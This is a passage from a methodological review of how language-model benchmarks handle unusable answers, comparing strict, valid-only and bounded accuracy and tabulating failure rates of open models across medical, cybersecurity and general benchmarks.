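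This result shows that the failure rate depends on the condition, but not how much dropping unusable answers changes the accuracy score. With 84,088 responses, even a difference of one or two points is easy to detect. Equal failure rates would not have proved that dropping these answers was safe either, because the failures could still have been concentrated on the hardest items in every condition.

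Unusable answers can distort a comparison even when they occur at similar rates. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 12 wordings of the instructions given to a judge model, which decided whether other models' responses to harmful requests were themselves harmful. The judge's output was unusable in 4.6% of cases, ranging only from 3.6% to 5.4% across wordings, and Zhang concluded that the failures were roughly random with respect to wording. The study measured the swing, which is the gap between the highest and lowest share of responses judged harmful across the wordings. For GPT-4.1, the swing was 2.1 points with unusable verdicts dropped, 2.2 with all of them counted as safe, and 5.5 with all of them counted as harmful. For MiniMax M2, an open model, it rose from 4.2 to 8.8. Both models rarely gave harmful responses, so the unusable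 verdicts were numerous compared with the harmful ones. The averages in this check are less dependable, because its figure for a third model, GLM-5 (6.4 points), does not match the main results (18.6).

In Temkit's data, the open model Qwen3 30B failed 28.4% of the time and the closed model Claude Opus 4.6 failed 22.3% of the time. Together they produced about two thirds of all the failures, often with replies that began "This depends on". The open model DeepSeek V4 Flash failed only four times in 8,190 responses. Temkit repeated the analysis without Opus and found the same main effect, d = −0.17, where d is the average shift in verdicts divided by its standard deviation.

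That check is weaker than it looks. Temkit attributes most of the difference in failure rates between conditions to Opus, but also reports that Opus's failure rate did not vary significantly between conditions. A model with a steady rate cannot be the main cause of that difference. Leaving out Qwen3 30B, which produced more of the failures, would have been more informative. The missing verdicts may also have been unusual, because a judge is most likely to reply "This depends on" to a borderline item, and earlier verdicts had about twice as much influence on items where the model's verdict was not already settled. Dropping those replies may have made that influence look smaller than it was.

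The last check makes no assumption about why responses are missing. Temkit replaced every unusable response with the verdict that would most weaken the effect, which moved d to −0.025, and then with the verdict that would most strengthen it, which moved d to −0.32. The effect has the same direction in both cases, but its size could be anything from almost nothing to nearly twice the reported figure. Temkit considers both extremes implausible because all the missing verdicts would have to shift the effect in the same direction. That is a fair assumption, but the data don't establish it. The range is wide for a 7% failure rate because the effect is only about five percentage points and responses are missing on both sides of the comparison.

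Such bounds assume that every usable answer was read correctly, so they do not cover misreadings. An earlier version of Temkit's extractor had more and broader patterns for "no" than for "yes". Correcting this changed 1,643 responses from "no" to "yes" and moved d from −0.14 to −0.17, while the failure rate barely changed, from 8.32% to 7.85%.

### Two usable answers in a thousand

Dropping unusable answers is most misleading when few answers remain. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. In one task from CTI-Bench, one of the eight benchmarks, the model reads the description of a software flaw and names the underlying type of weakness. The published scoring code divides the number of correct answers by the number of usable answers. Gemma 4 31B gave two usable answers to 1,000 questions,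 and both were right, so the code reported an accuracy of 100.0%, the highest of the ten models. Strict accuracy would have been 0.2%.

Neither figure is much evidence of what Gemma 4 knows, because the bounds run from 0.2% to 100%. When Berriche and colleagues ran the task again with prompts, generation settings and extraction standardised across models, Gemma 4 scored 70.9%. A model with that accuracy has about an even chance of getting any two questions right, so the perfect score was unremarkable.

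The re-run used the same questions, so it allows the scoring rules to be checked against something close to full accuracy. The check is imperfect because the models wrote new responses under changed conditions. The table covers six cases from two CTI-Bench tasks in which the two rules' scores differed by more than five points. Primus-Nemotron 70B and Foundation-Sec 8B are open models adapted for cybersecurity. The share of usable answers, v, is the strict score divided by the valid-only score, and the bounds are calculated from the same two scores.

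| Task and model | Usable | Strict | Valid-only | Bounds | Re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness type, Gemma 4 31B | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100.0% | 0.2–100% | 70.9% |
| Weakness type, Primus-Nemotron 70B | 13% | 9.1% | 71.7% | 9–96% | 65.3% |
| Weakness type, Foundation-Sec 8B | 92% | 63.6% | 69.1% | 64–72% | 69.4% |
| Multiple choice, Gemma 4 31B | 24% | 12.9% | 52.9% | 13–89% | 74.4% |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.3 70B | 37% | 24.7% | 66.1% | 25–87% | 65.6% |
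| Multiple choice, Qwen3.6 35B | 90% | 67.2% | 74.9% | 67–78% | 73.0% |

All six re-run scores fall within the bounds. Strict accuracy was too low every time, by 6 to 71 points. Valid-only accuracy came within two points of the re-run score in three cases, including Llama 3.3 70B, which had given no usable answer to 63% of the questions. Its failures seem to have had little to do with whether it could answer correctly. For Gemma 4 on the multiple-choice task, valid-only accuracy was 21 points too low, so the answers the extractor could read were less accurate than the model's answers overall. A high failure rate makes a large error in valid-only accuracy possible, but it doesn't show whether there is one or in which direction.

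The same problem affects graded scores. AthenaBench, another of the audited benchmarks, asks models to rate the severity of software flaws by writing a CVSS vector, a string of codes in a standard format. A model scores higher the closer its rating is to the official one. The published code drops every response without a readable vector, which affected nine of the ten models. Berriche and colleagues kept these responses and assigned them the largest possible error, the equivalent of marking them wrong. The nine scores fell by up to 85.4 points, with a median fall of 55.9. The resulting scores are lower bounds, not corrected values.

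Accuracy scores can't be meaningfully compared across tasks when some count only the usable answers and others count all of them. Gemma 4's 100.0% on the weakness task used only the usable answers, while its 9.5% on a third benchmark, SecEval, used all of them. In the re-run it scored 70.9% on the weakness task and 78.3% on SecEval, the reverse of the original ranking. Part of the low SecEval score came from a prompt that led the model to choose one option where several were right, but an average of the two original scores would have been uninterpretable even without that problem.

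### Where the rule hardly matters

Strict and valid-only accuracy differ by a(1 − v), where a is the accuracy on valid answers and v is the share of answers that are valid. This difference is at most the failure rate, 1 − v, so if a model fails on 2% of questions, its two scores differ by at most two percentage points. Several recent studies have failure rates this low.

*Omni2Web* (Han, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 open and closed models on 918 recordings of people pointing at a web page and describing the changes they wanted. It ranked the models separately on editing the page directly, on writing out the requested changes, and on how well another model could carry out those written instructions. Unusable outputs scored zero. Dropping them instead left the same model first in all three rankings and hardly changed the order below (the rank correlation was at least 0.989, where 1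 means an identical order). No score moved by more than 2.21 points, and no model had more than 41 unusable outputs in any ranking.

Claude Opus 5, a closed model, had 41 unusable outputs in the ranking for direct editing. It scored 47.37 out of 100 with those outputs counted as zeros and about 49.6 with them excluded. The leader, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 51.17 and had no unusable outputs, so excluding them cuts its lead from 3.8 points to 1.6. Claude Opus 5 would have needed an average of about 85 on the 41 missing tasks to overtake it, far above its average on the rest. That is possible in principle, so the bounds on the two scores technically overlap, but a reader can be fairly confident about the order.

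Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) calculated bounds on accuracy in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*. Their benchmark contains problems such as scheduling a meeting or choosing an apartment for a group, and the model has to decide whether to act, ask a question first or propose relaxing a requirement. The open model GPT-OSS 120B attempted 8,640 tasks, and 185 of its responses were still incomplete after retries with larger token budgets. Its accuracy was 83.46% with incomplete responses counted as wrong (strict accuracy), 85.29% with them excluded (valid-only accuracy) and 85.60% with them counted as correct (the upper bound).

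Only one incomplete response came from the 2,880 smallest problems, compared with 149 from the 2,880 largest, so Li and colleagues rightly warn against treating the completed tasks as an unbiased sample. They report results by size for half of the tasks, and in that half valid-only accuracy varied little with size, at 84.3% for small problems, 86.4% for medium ones and 85.4% for large ones. Giving the three sizes equal weight, as in the example of model B, corrects for the imbalance in size and yields 85.4%, the same as dropping the incomplete responses.

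The scoring rule still affects one conclusion, about how much accuracy declines as problems become more complex. Under strict scoring, accuracy falls from 85.5% on medium problems to 80.8% on large ones, but among completed responses it falls by only one point. Responses that ran out of tokens therefore account for nearly four fifths of the decline under strict scoring.

Li and colleagues also scored the tasks in matched pairs and in groups of six, where the model gets credit only if every decision is right.

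| Unit of scoring | Strict | Incomplete units dropped | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single task | 83.46% | 85.29% | 85.60% |
| Pair | 70.12% | 72.95% | 73.45% |
| Group of six | 34.86% | 38.73% | 36.53% |

Dropping incomplete groups of six gives an accuracy above the upper bound, so no set of missing answers could have produced it. The score is too high because dropping these groups discards known failures. In 120 of the 144 incomplete groups, the model had made a mistake on another task, so the group had failed whatever the missing answer was. While 2.1% of single tasks have an incomplete response, 10% of groups of six are incomplete, because one missing response makes the whole group incomplete.

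The weakest of the reassuring results comes from medicine. In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) gave 15 open models pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one sentence, which contained an error in one of the notes. A model got credit for a pair only if it flagged the faulty note and cleared the correct one. They first calculated scores without the pairs that had an unusable verdict, then recalculated them with random verdicts replacing the unusable ones. Every model's score changed by less than half a point.

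However, the random verdicts used to fill the gaps were right as often as the model's verdicts were overall. This sets q roughly equal to a, as dropping already does, so the two methods were bound to agree closely. Filling the gaps with all-wrong and then all-right verdicts would have been a real test. Dropping whole pairs also discards some known failures, as happened with the groups of six. A better reason to trust the scores is that failures were uncommon. Only nine of the 240 runs had a failure rate above 5%. The worst, at 24.5%, was a run of UltraMedical 8B on Chinese notes. It was one of 16 runs in that model's average, so someone choosing a model for Chinese notes should look at it separately.

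### What a report has to state

Researchers who report an accuracy score should state whether they counted unusable answers as wrong, dropped them from the average or replaced them with a guess. Berriche and colleagues propose recording this in an "evaluation pipeline card", along with the prompt, the generation settings, the extractor and the method of averaging. They want one card for each task, because tasks within the same benchmark can follow different rules. They also want a machine-readable version, so that sites that collect scores can check whether two results are comparable.

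Benchmark reports should give the failure rate for each model and each task so that readers can convert one accuracy score into another. For example, a valid-only accuracy of 80% with a failure rate of 20% means a strict accuracy of 64% and an upper bound of 84%. An overall rate does not allow this because failure rates can vary widely between models. The 7.09% in Temkit's study is an average over models whose rates ranged from 0.05% to 28.4%. Where few answers are usable, reports should also give the counts, since "two out of two" is harder to misunderstand than "100%".

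Readers can work out the bounds for a single right-or-wrong score from the failure rate. They cannot do so for scores based on pairs, groups or differences between conditions, because the result depends on which responses are missing together. Researchers who use such scores should publish the bounds, as Li and colleagues did.

Researchers should also store and release the raw responses. Anyone can then apply a different extractor or scoring rule without running the model again, which may be impossible once a company has withdrawn or updated it. Temkit could correct the lopsided extractor only because the original responses were still available. Raw responses also let people read the unusable ones, which is the most direct way to learn about q. If readers found a clear and correct answer in 60 of model B's 200 unusable responses, its full accuracy would be at least 70%, whatever the other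 140 contained.

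## How often do open models fail to give a usable answer?

Published failure rates for open models range from 0% to 100%, sometimes even for the same model. Llama 3 70B gave usable answers to practically every question in a school science test but to none of 60 competition mathematics problems, although both prompts asked for the answer in the same form. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 report rates for many open models side by side. Most of their rates are a few percent on easy multiple-choice questions and much higher on hard or unusual tasks. The studies also differ in what they count as a failure.

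### Five small models on medical questions

In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, Hariprasad (2026) tested five open models that can run on an ordinary computer, since a rural clinic may have nothing more powerful. Four are instruction-tuned: Phi-3 Mini, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B. The fifth, Meditron-7B, is a version of Llama 2 that researchers at the Swiss university EPFL trained further on medical papers and guidelines but did not instruction-tune.

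The test used 200 questions from each of three collections. MedQA's come from the US medical licensing exam and MedMCQA's from Indian medical entrance exams. PubMedQA's are research questions to be answered yes, no or maybe, each accompanied by the abstract of a medical paper. Hariprasad put every question in five wordings, from formal academic language to a role-play in which the model is a physician sitting an exam, so each model produced 1,000 responses per collection. Each response was limited to ten tokens. The extractor took the first standalone letter from A to D, or the first "yes", "no" or "maybe", and labelled a response UNKNOWN if it found neither. The table shows the share of UNKNOWN responses.

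| Collection | Phi-3 Mini (3.8B) | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Gemma 2 (2B) | Mistral (7B) | Meditron (7B, not tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 10.5% | 0.8% | 2.1% | 4.7% | 22.8% |
| MedMCQA | 4.6% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 4.7% | 22.4% |
| PubMedQA | 0.0% | 2.8% | 1.3% | 7.2% | 99.0% |

Ten of the twelve rates for the tuned models are below 5%. Mistral, the largest of the four, failed more often than the two smallest on all three collections. Phi-3 Mini had the highest rate on MedQA and the lowest on PubMedQA, so the ranking of models by failure rate changes from one collection to another.

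Meditron failed on between a fifth and a quarter of questions in the two multiple-choice collections, but this is probably an average of two very different rates that depend on the wording. On MedQA, its accuracy was 4.0% with the wording called Original and between 26.5% and 30.5% with the other four. Unusable answers count as wrong in these figures, so the simplest explanation is that Meditron seldom produced a letter in reply to the Original wording. If the letters it did produce were right about 29% of the time, as with the other wordings, then its eight correct answers out of 200 imply about 28 usable answers and 172 failures. Those would be three quarters of its 228 failures on MedQA, and its failure rate with the other four wordings would be only about 7%.

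MedMCQA shows the same pattern, with 4.0% accuracy for the Original wording and 29.5% to 33.5% for the others. Hariprasad concludes that Meditron's failures reflect a basic inability to give structured responses rather than sensitivity to the prompt. The accuracies contradict this for two of the three collections.

On PubMedQA, Meditron almost always failed to give a usable answer with every wording. The paper reports this as "99 of 100 responses", but the design had 1,000 responses, so the 99.0% failure rate means 990 failures. Based on the accuracies for the five wordings, four of the ten usable answers were correct.

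The extractor may explain part of the jump from 23% to 99%. If Meditron sometimes continued the prompt with another exam question, as untuned models do, the extractor would have counted an opening such as "A 38-year-old woman" as option A. The model is less likely to produce a "yes" or "maybe" by accident. Meditron's accuracy on MedQA was close to the 25% expected from guessing, which fits this explanation but would also fit a model that picks letters without knowing the answer.

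The ten-token limit caused some of the tuned models' failures, as Hariprasad acknowledges. Phi-3 Mini's reply to one role-play prompt was cut off mid-word, at "The correct answer is A: Inferior v". A slightly longer introduction would have pushed the letter past the limit. Phi-3 Mini's accuracy on MedQA was 26.5% with the role-play and averaged 45% with the other wordings. Hariprasad suggests that playing a role distracts small models from the question, but replies cut off before the answer letter could produce the same drop. If cutoffs explain the whole drop, about 80 of Phi-3 Mini's 105 failures on MedQA came from the role-play alone. This figure is an estimate, as is the calculation for Meditron, because the published tables do not give failure rates by wording.

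All five models date from 2023 or 2024, and the study appeared in March 2026. Its rates are therefore better evidence about small models from those years than about the ones a clinic would choose now.

### Exact match on the findings of medical reviews

Failure rates were much higher in a medical test with longer prompts and a stricter extractor. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) introduced MedEvidence, a benchmark of 284 questions based on 100 systematic reviews, which pool the results of earlier studies. Each question asks how an outcome, such as the risk of stroke, compares between two treatments, and the model receives the abstracts or full texts of the earlier studies. The five valid answers are "higher", "lower", "no difference", "insufficient data" and "uncertain effect".

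The prompt asks for a rationale, an answer in full sentences and a final field labelled "Answer" containing exactly one of the five options. The test program ignores capitalization and surrounding spaces in this field. Any other difference from the five options makes the answer invalid, and it is counted as wrong.

Polzak and colleagues tested 24 models, 21 of them open. Eight open models had valid rates below 60%, so they failed on more than 40% of the questions:

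- OpenBioLLM 8B and 70B, and HuatuoGPT-o1 7B and 70B, all four of which had extra training in medicine
- Llama 3.0 8B and Llama 3.1 8B
- Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick

OpenBioLLM 8B gave no valid answers. Only two models gave valid answers 100% of the time: Llama 3.3 70B and a version of it that DeepSeek retrained to reason at length.

Some of the failures were correct answers with added formatting. DeepSeek V3, the most accurate model in the test, compared two ways of caring for newborns and correctly answered that mortality was "Lower" with one of them, but put the word in bold. The program did not remove the asterisks that mark bold type, so it found no match, and Polzak and colleagues list the response as an instruction-following failure. But their own prompt has the field names in bold, so the model had only extended that style to its answer. They do not report how many other failures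 were of this kind.

OpenBioLLM 8B gave no valid answers to 284 questions, which suggests one recurring mismatch more than 284 separate lapses. Polzak and colleagues then had the model summarise each article and grade its evidence before answering in the same format. Its accuracy rose from zero, so it must have produced at least some valid answers.

Long prompts may have caused other failures. When the researchers replaced full texts with abstracts, the accuracy of HuatuoGPT-o1 70B rose by 24.8 percentage points, even though abstracts contain less information. They take this as a sign that some models cannot handle long inputs. They do not report how the valid rate changed, so the gain could come from more usable answers, better answers or both. Length cannot fully explain the eight low rates, because the test allowed Llama 4 Scout inputs of up to a million tokens.

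On average, 58.1% of a model's valid answers were correct. Polzak and colleagues rightly conclude that formatting errors alone do not explain the poor scores, but formatting still matters a lot for the lowest-ranked models. A model with a valid rate of 60% and average accuracy on its valid answers would score 35%. If it always followed the format and did equally well on the remaining questions, it would score 58%.

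### Thirty-six models with one answer format

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest set of failure rates. It covers 36 instruction-tuned open models from 11 families, with 135 million to 70 billion parameters, on 15 existing benchmarks. Six benchmarks are multiple-choice, four require answering a question with words from a given passage (context extraction), and five pose mathematics problems without answer options (open-form mathematics).

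Every prompt included an instruction to end the response with "Final answer: X". The model could reason before that line, within a limit of 2,048 tokens. A response counted as unusable if the extractor could not find the line. The table gives failure rates for three well-known model families, as unweighted averages over the benchmarks in each group. The last column excludes AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, which each contain 30 problems from a US mathematics competition.

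| Model | Multiple choice | Context extraction | Mathematics | Mathematics without AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 14.2% | 36.8% | 67.8% | 46.3% |
| Llama 3 3B | 22.0% | 21.2% | 29.3% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8% | 6.9% | 26.6% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.4% | 0.1% | 64.8% | 41.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 4.9% | 0.3% | 50.7% | 25.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.6% | 0.0% | 15.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.3% | 0.2% | 15.3% | 3.2% |
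| Gemma 3 27B | 0.8% | 0.0% | 12.4% | 1.9% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.7% | 12.3% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 2.4% | 0.0% | 25.9% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.9% | 0.0% | 25.0% | 2.8% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 2.8% | 0.0% | 20.6% | 2.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 2.0% | 0.0% | 20.1% | 2.3% |

The averages for mathematics depend heavily on the 60 AIME problems, which make up two of the five benchmarks in the group. Qwen 3 32B had a plain average failure rate of about 20%, but only 2.3% without AIME. Llama 3 70B failed on every AIME problem, but also on 92.1% of MATH (a large set of competition problems for school students) and 25.4% of GSM8K. The much smaller Llama 3 8B failed on 18.5% of MATH and 1.2% of GSM8K.

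### How many of the unusable answers were right

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also used Nemotron-Super, an open model from Nvidia, to compare every response with the correct answer and judge whether it was right, regardless of format. To check these judgments, eleven people supplied 3,212 labels, 97.5% of which matched the model's.

These verdicts make it possible to calculate q, the share of unusable answers that were in fact right. The table shows seven cases.

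| Model and benchmark | Failure rate | Right but unusable, as a share of all responses | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 25.4% | 24.2% | 95% |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 92.1% | 71.5% | 78% |
| OLMo 3 32B, GPQA | 51.1% | 22.3% | 44% |
| Llama 3 1B, MATH | 84.9% | 25.5% | 30% |
| EuroLLM 1.7B, MMLU | 94.1% | 24.6% | 26% |
| Qwen 3 32B, AIME 2024 | 50.0% | 6.7% | 13% |
| Llama 3 8B, AIME 2024 | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0% |

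Llama 3 70B had solved most of the problems counted as failures and had only left out the required last line. Strict accuracy, which sets q to zero, therefore greatly understates its mathematical ability. For Llama 3 8B on AIME, strict accuracy is exactly right. EuroLLM 1.7B's unusable answers on MMLU were right about as often as random guesses among four options, which is what random fill assumes. No single scoring rule suits all seven cases, and the failure rate does not indicate which one to use, since rates of 50.0% and 51.1% appear in the table with values of q as far apart as 13% and 44%.

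### Accuracy lost after extraction

A usable answer can still receive the wrong mark, because the scorer has to compare the extracted text with the correct answer. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues split the difference between the scorer's accuracy and Nemotron's into two parts:

change in accuracy = −E + M

E is the share of all responses that were right but unusable. M covers the responses from which the extractor obtained an answer. It is the share that the scorer wrongly marked as right, minus the share that it wrongly marked as wrong. M is usually negative, but it can be positive if the scorer accepts too many wrong answers.

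The table shows the split in percentage points. The last column shows how many places the model moved among the 36 models when ranked by the scorer's marks instead of Nemotron's, averaged over the benchmarks in the group.

| Model and group | Failure rate | −E | M | Change in accuracy | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, mathematics | 64.8% | −29.0 | −1.4 | −30.4 | down 13.3 |
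| Llama 3 70B, context extraction | 0.1% | −0.1 | −18.3 | −18.4 | up 6.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B, context extraction | 0.0% | 0.0 | −30.8 | −30.8 | down 1.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B, multiple choice | 1.6% | −0.2 | +0.5 | +0.3 | up 6.2 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B, multiple choice | 0.0% | 0.0 | −20.8 | −20.8 | down 2.8 |
| Qwen 3 14B, multiple choice | 2.8% | −0.7 | −18.6 | −19.3 | down 13.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B, multiple choice | 2.0% | −0.5 | −23.3 | −23.8 | down 17.6 |

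Gemma 3 4B almost never left out the "Final answer:" line in context extraction, yet it lost about 31 points. The 12B and 27B versions lost 28 and 29. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues attribute such losses mostly to wordy answers. The scorer for context extraction uses ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both the model's answer and the correct answer. Precision (P) is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the model's answer, and recall (R) is its length divided by the length of the correct answer. The F1 formula, 2PR / (P + R), combines them.

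Suppose the correct answer is "Paris" and the model writes "Final answer: The treaty was signed in Paris". The shared sequence is one word long and the model's answer is six, so P = 1/6, R = 1 and the score is about 0.29. This is below the study's default cut-off of 0.5, so the answer counts as wrong. The prompt asked for the exact words from the passage, so the wordy answer also departs from the instruction. The failure rate doesn't include this case because it is based only on whether the "Final answer" line is present.

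Formatting causes similar losses in mathematics. Falcon 3 7B ended its answer to a geometry problem with "Final answer:" and the correct value, 45, in a LaTeX box, but the scorer did not count it as correct. For multiple choice, the scorer requires an exact match with the letter, so a model that writes "Final answer: B) Jupiter" would lose the point. Such formatting could explain the Qwen models' losses.

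The changes in rank depend on how unevenly the losses are spread across models. Gemma 3 4B rose six places on multiple choice although its score hardly changed, because the scorer lowered many other models' scores. On GPQA, the hardest of the six multiple-choice tests, Qwen 3 32B fell 26 places. In context extraction, the 13 models from the three families all lost between 12 and 31 points, and none moved more than about seven places.

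The failure rate would alert a reader to only one of the two largest drops in rank. Llama 3 70B dropped 13 places in mathematics because 65% of its answers were unusable. Qwen 3 32B dropped almost 18 places on multiple choice, even though its failure rate was only 2%.

Another experiment in the study shows how much of the scorer's error comes from unusable answers. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a small judge model, BERT-as-a-Judge. On multiple choice, the ordinary scorer agreed with Nemotron on 88.8% of responses. Agreement rose to 90.5% when the small model replaced the scorer only on unusable answers, and to 97.7% when it marked every response. Unusable answers therefore accounted for about a fifth of this improvement. Their share was about a seventh in context extraction and two fifths in mathematics.

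These losses were measured with one scorer that uses fairly simple matching rules. A few extra rules, such as ignoring the text after an option letter, might recover many of the points. The study was also designed to show the advantages of a new judge over such rules. Human readers' labels still support its main finding, since Nemotron's verdicts agreed with at least 96% of them on every benchmark.

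Whether a response counts as unusable or is wrongly marked depends partly on the benchmark's rules. The extractor used by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues accepts any text after "Final answer:", so a right answer in an unexpected form counts as usable but is then marked wrong. MedEvidence accepts only the five listed options, so the same answer would be invalid. Under MedEvidence's rule, Qwen 3 32B's failure rate on multiple choice in this study would have been about 25% or more instead of 2%, because at least 23.3% of its responses gave a right answer in a form that the scorer did not match. Part of the difference between the high rates in MedEvidence and the low ones in this study may therefore come from the rules rather than the models.

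### Size, family and task

Failure rates vary most among very small models. On MMLU, the 17 models with fewer than 4 billion parameters had failure rates from 0.1% (Qwen 3 0.6B) to 97.6% (Hugging Face's 135-million-parameter SmolLM2). The 19 larger models each failed on at most 2.6% of questions.

Beyond that size, extra parameters do not reliably lower the failure rate. On GPQA, it rose from 22.3% for OLMo 3 7B to 51.1% for OLMo 3 32B, and from 4.9% for the 8B version of the Swiss model Apertus to 21.2% for the 70B version. In the medical studies, Mistral 7B failed more often than models less than half its size, and Llama 4 Maverick, a newer model with 400 billion parameters, had a valid rate below 60% where Llama 3.3 70B reached 100%.

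Failure rates can differ widely between families, even for models of the same size. EuroLLM 1.7B failed on 84.9% of multiple-choice questions on average, while SmolLM2 1.7B failed on 0.2%. In context extraction, all the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models had failure rates close to zero, but among the Llama 3 models only the 70B did. A family's failure rate on one task does not reliably predict its rate on another. EuroLLM 1.7B almost never produced the required line on MMLU, but it did so for 93.7% of GSM8K problems, compared with 74.6% for Llama 3 70B.

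Models fail more often on harder questions, even when the answer format is the same. ARC-Easy, a test of school science, and GPQA both ask for a single letter after "Final answer:", but 33 of the 36 models failed more often on GPQA. Among the 19 larger models, the median failure rate on GPQA was 9.6%, while the highest on ARC-Easy was 0.4%. Hard questions probably lead models to reason for longer, making them more likely to run out of tokens or omit the final answer line, but the study does not separate these causes. Because failure rates differ between the tests, the answers are not missing completely at random.

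Failure rates also depend on the kind of output required. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) compares how well models produce language that suits its context with how well they judge it. Failures were most severe when models had to generate text. In one generation task, Qwen 3 14B gave no responses that the extractor could read, and Qwen 3 8B gave none in either generation or judging. In another, OLMo 2 13B gave readable output only 38.1% of the time, while most other models had few failures. By comparison, Qwen 3 14B failed on 0.3% of MMLU questions, which required a single letter at the end.

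## What in a model's training makes it fail?

Researchers have suggested that high failure rates may come from instruction tuning that covers too few answer formats, later training on a specialist subject, or small model size. To isolate one cause, a study must compare models that differ only in that respect, using the same questions, prompt and extractor, but most published comparisons involve models that differ in several ways. The best evidence concerns fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning can raise or lower the failure rate, apparently depending on how closely the examples match the test's format.

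### Letters, numbers and Roman numerals

Instruction tuning uses a limited set of example tasks, so a model might learn the formats common in that set rather than learn to follow format instructions in general. Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, looked for this problem by changing only the labels of multiple-choice options. They gave 20 instruction-tuned open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, questions from MMLU and MMLU-Pro in three versions, with options labeled by letters, numbers or Roman numerals. If the correct answer was B in the first version, it was 2 in the second and II in the third. The prompt listed the labels and told the model to respond with only the label. A response counted as correct only if it exactly matched the right label.

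The table shows averages over the 20 models. A failure is any response that is not one of the listed labels.

| Labels | Accuracy, MMLU | Accuracy, MMLU-Pro | Failure rate, MMLU-Pro | Failure rate with three worked examples, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 63.1% | 35.5% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Letters | 42.2% | 22.3% | 48.8% | 41.8% |
| Roman numerals | 32.6% | 20.2% | 55.9% | 43.9% |

The 20.2% average accuracy for Roman numerals is slightly too high. It includes a score of 53.1% for a 70B Llama model that produced a valid Roman numeral in only 16.5% of its responses, and under exact matching its accuracy can't exceed 16.5%. The true average is at most about 18%.

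Llama 3.1 70B had the widest spread. On MMLU it scored 80.6% with numbers, 47.5% with letters and 8.4% with Roman numerals, a range of 72.2 points. Lim and Lim ran the 70B models on only 5% of the questions, about 700 for MMLU, but sampling error can't explain a gap that large. A lack of knowledge can't explain it either, since the questions were the same. On MMLU-Pro, the same model's failure rate was 0% with numbers, 68% with letters and 89% with Roman numerals.

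In another version of the test, Lim and Lim deleted the text of the options and left only the labels, so that knowledge could not help. A model that picked labels at random would score about 25% on MMLU. The 17 models in this test averaged 23.3% with numbers, but only 13.9% with letters and 13.0% with Roman numerals. Most of the shortfall must come from responses that were not valid labels.

Many of the invalid responses were numbers. When Lim and Lim accepted numbers as well as the requested labels, the count of models with more than 80% acceptable responses rose from 7 to 13. A model that replies "2" when the prompt asks for a letter has not followed the instruction, even if its choice is clear.

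The experiment isolates the effect of the labels within each model but doesn't identify which part of training caused it. Lim and Lim blame instruction tuning in one passage and pretraining in another, and elsewhere they leave the question open. They also compared five base models with their tuned versions on MMLU-Pro, with and without worked examples. Tuning raised average accuracy in nine of the ten comparisons but narrowed the gap between label styles in only five. For Qwen 14B without worked examples, it added 30 points with Roman numerals and one point with numbers. For Qwen 1.5B, it added five points with numbers and almost nothing with the other labels. Either instruction tuning or pretraining could explain these results.

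Three worked examples, each with an answer in the required style, changed average accuracy on MMLU-Pro by about three points with letters and Roman numerals and hardly at all with numbers. None of these changes was statistically significant, and Lim and Lim conclude that examples are ineffective. But their test only checks whether the models tended to change in the same direction, and some models changed a lot. Llama 3.1 70B's failure rate fell from 89% to 17% with Roman numerals and from 68% to 32% with letters, while Qwen 14B's rose from 3% to 20% with letters. A model that can pick up the format from three examples is still able to produce it, but its training seems to have left it with a strong default that the written instruction alone did not override.

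The test set-up also contributed to these failures. Llama 3 70B failed on only 2.4% of multiple-choice questions when Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues let it reason before giving a letter, while Lim and Lim rejected any response with text around the label. In *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?*, Chen and Li (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to judge each factual claim twice, once from each of two alternative sets of evidence. At least one response was invalid in 14.0% of these pairs when the model had to reply with a letter code, and in 8.2% when it had to write the verdict in words. Many of the invalid responses had reached the 16-token limit. Letters were again the harder format, but the failure rate was far below the 85% that Lim and Lim found for letters with an 8B Llama model.

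### Training on a specialist subject

Models with extra training in one field often have trouble with answer formats. *LiveProteinBench* (Rong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested general and protein-specific models on 12 kinds of four-option question about newly catalogued proteins. The prompt asked for two numbered entries, the first with the reasoning and the second with the answer letter. The pass rate is the share of responses that followed this layout exactly. The table gives each model's lowest and highest pass rates across the 12 tasks, and its average accuracy.

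| Model | Kind | Pass rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | General, closed | 96–100% | 60.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | General, open | 99–100% | 39.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General, closed | 41–100% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | General, open | 62–92% | 40.2% |
| InternVL3 78B | General, open | 0–3% | 26.1% |
| EvoLlama 8B | Protein, open | 40–85% | 24.3% |
| BioMedGPT-R1 17B | Protein, open | 0% | 31.8% |
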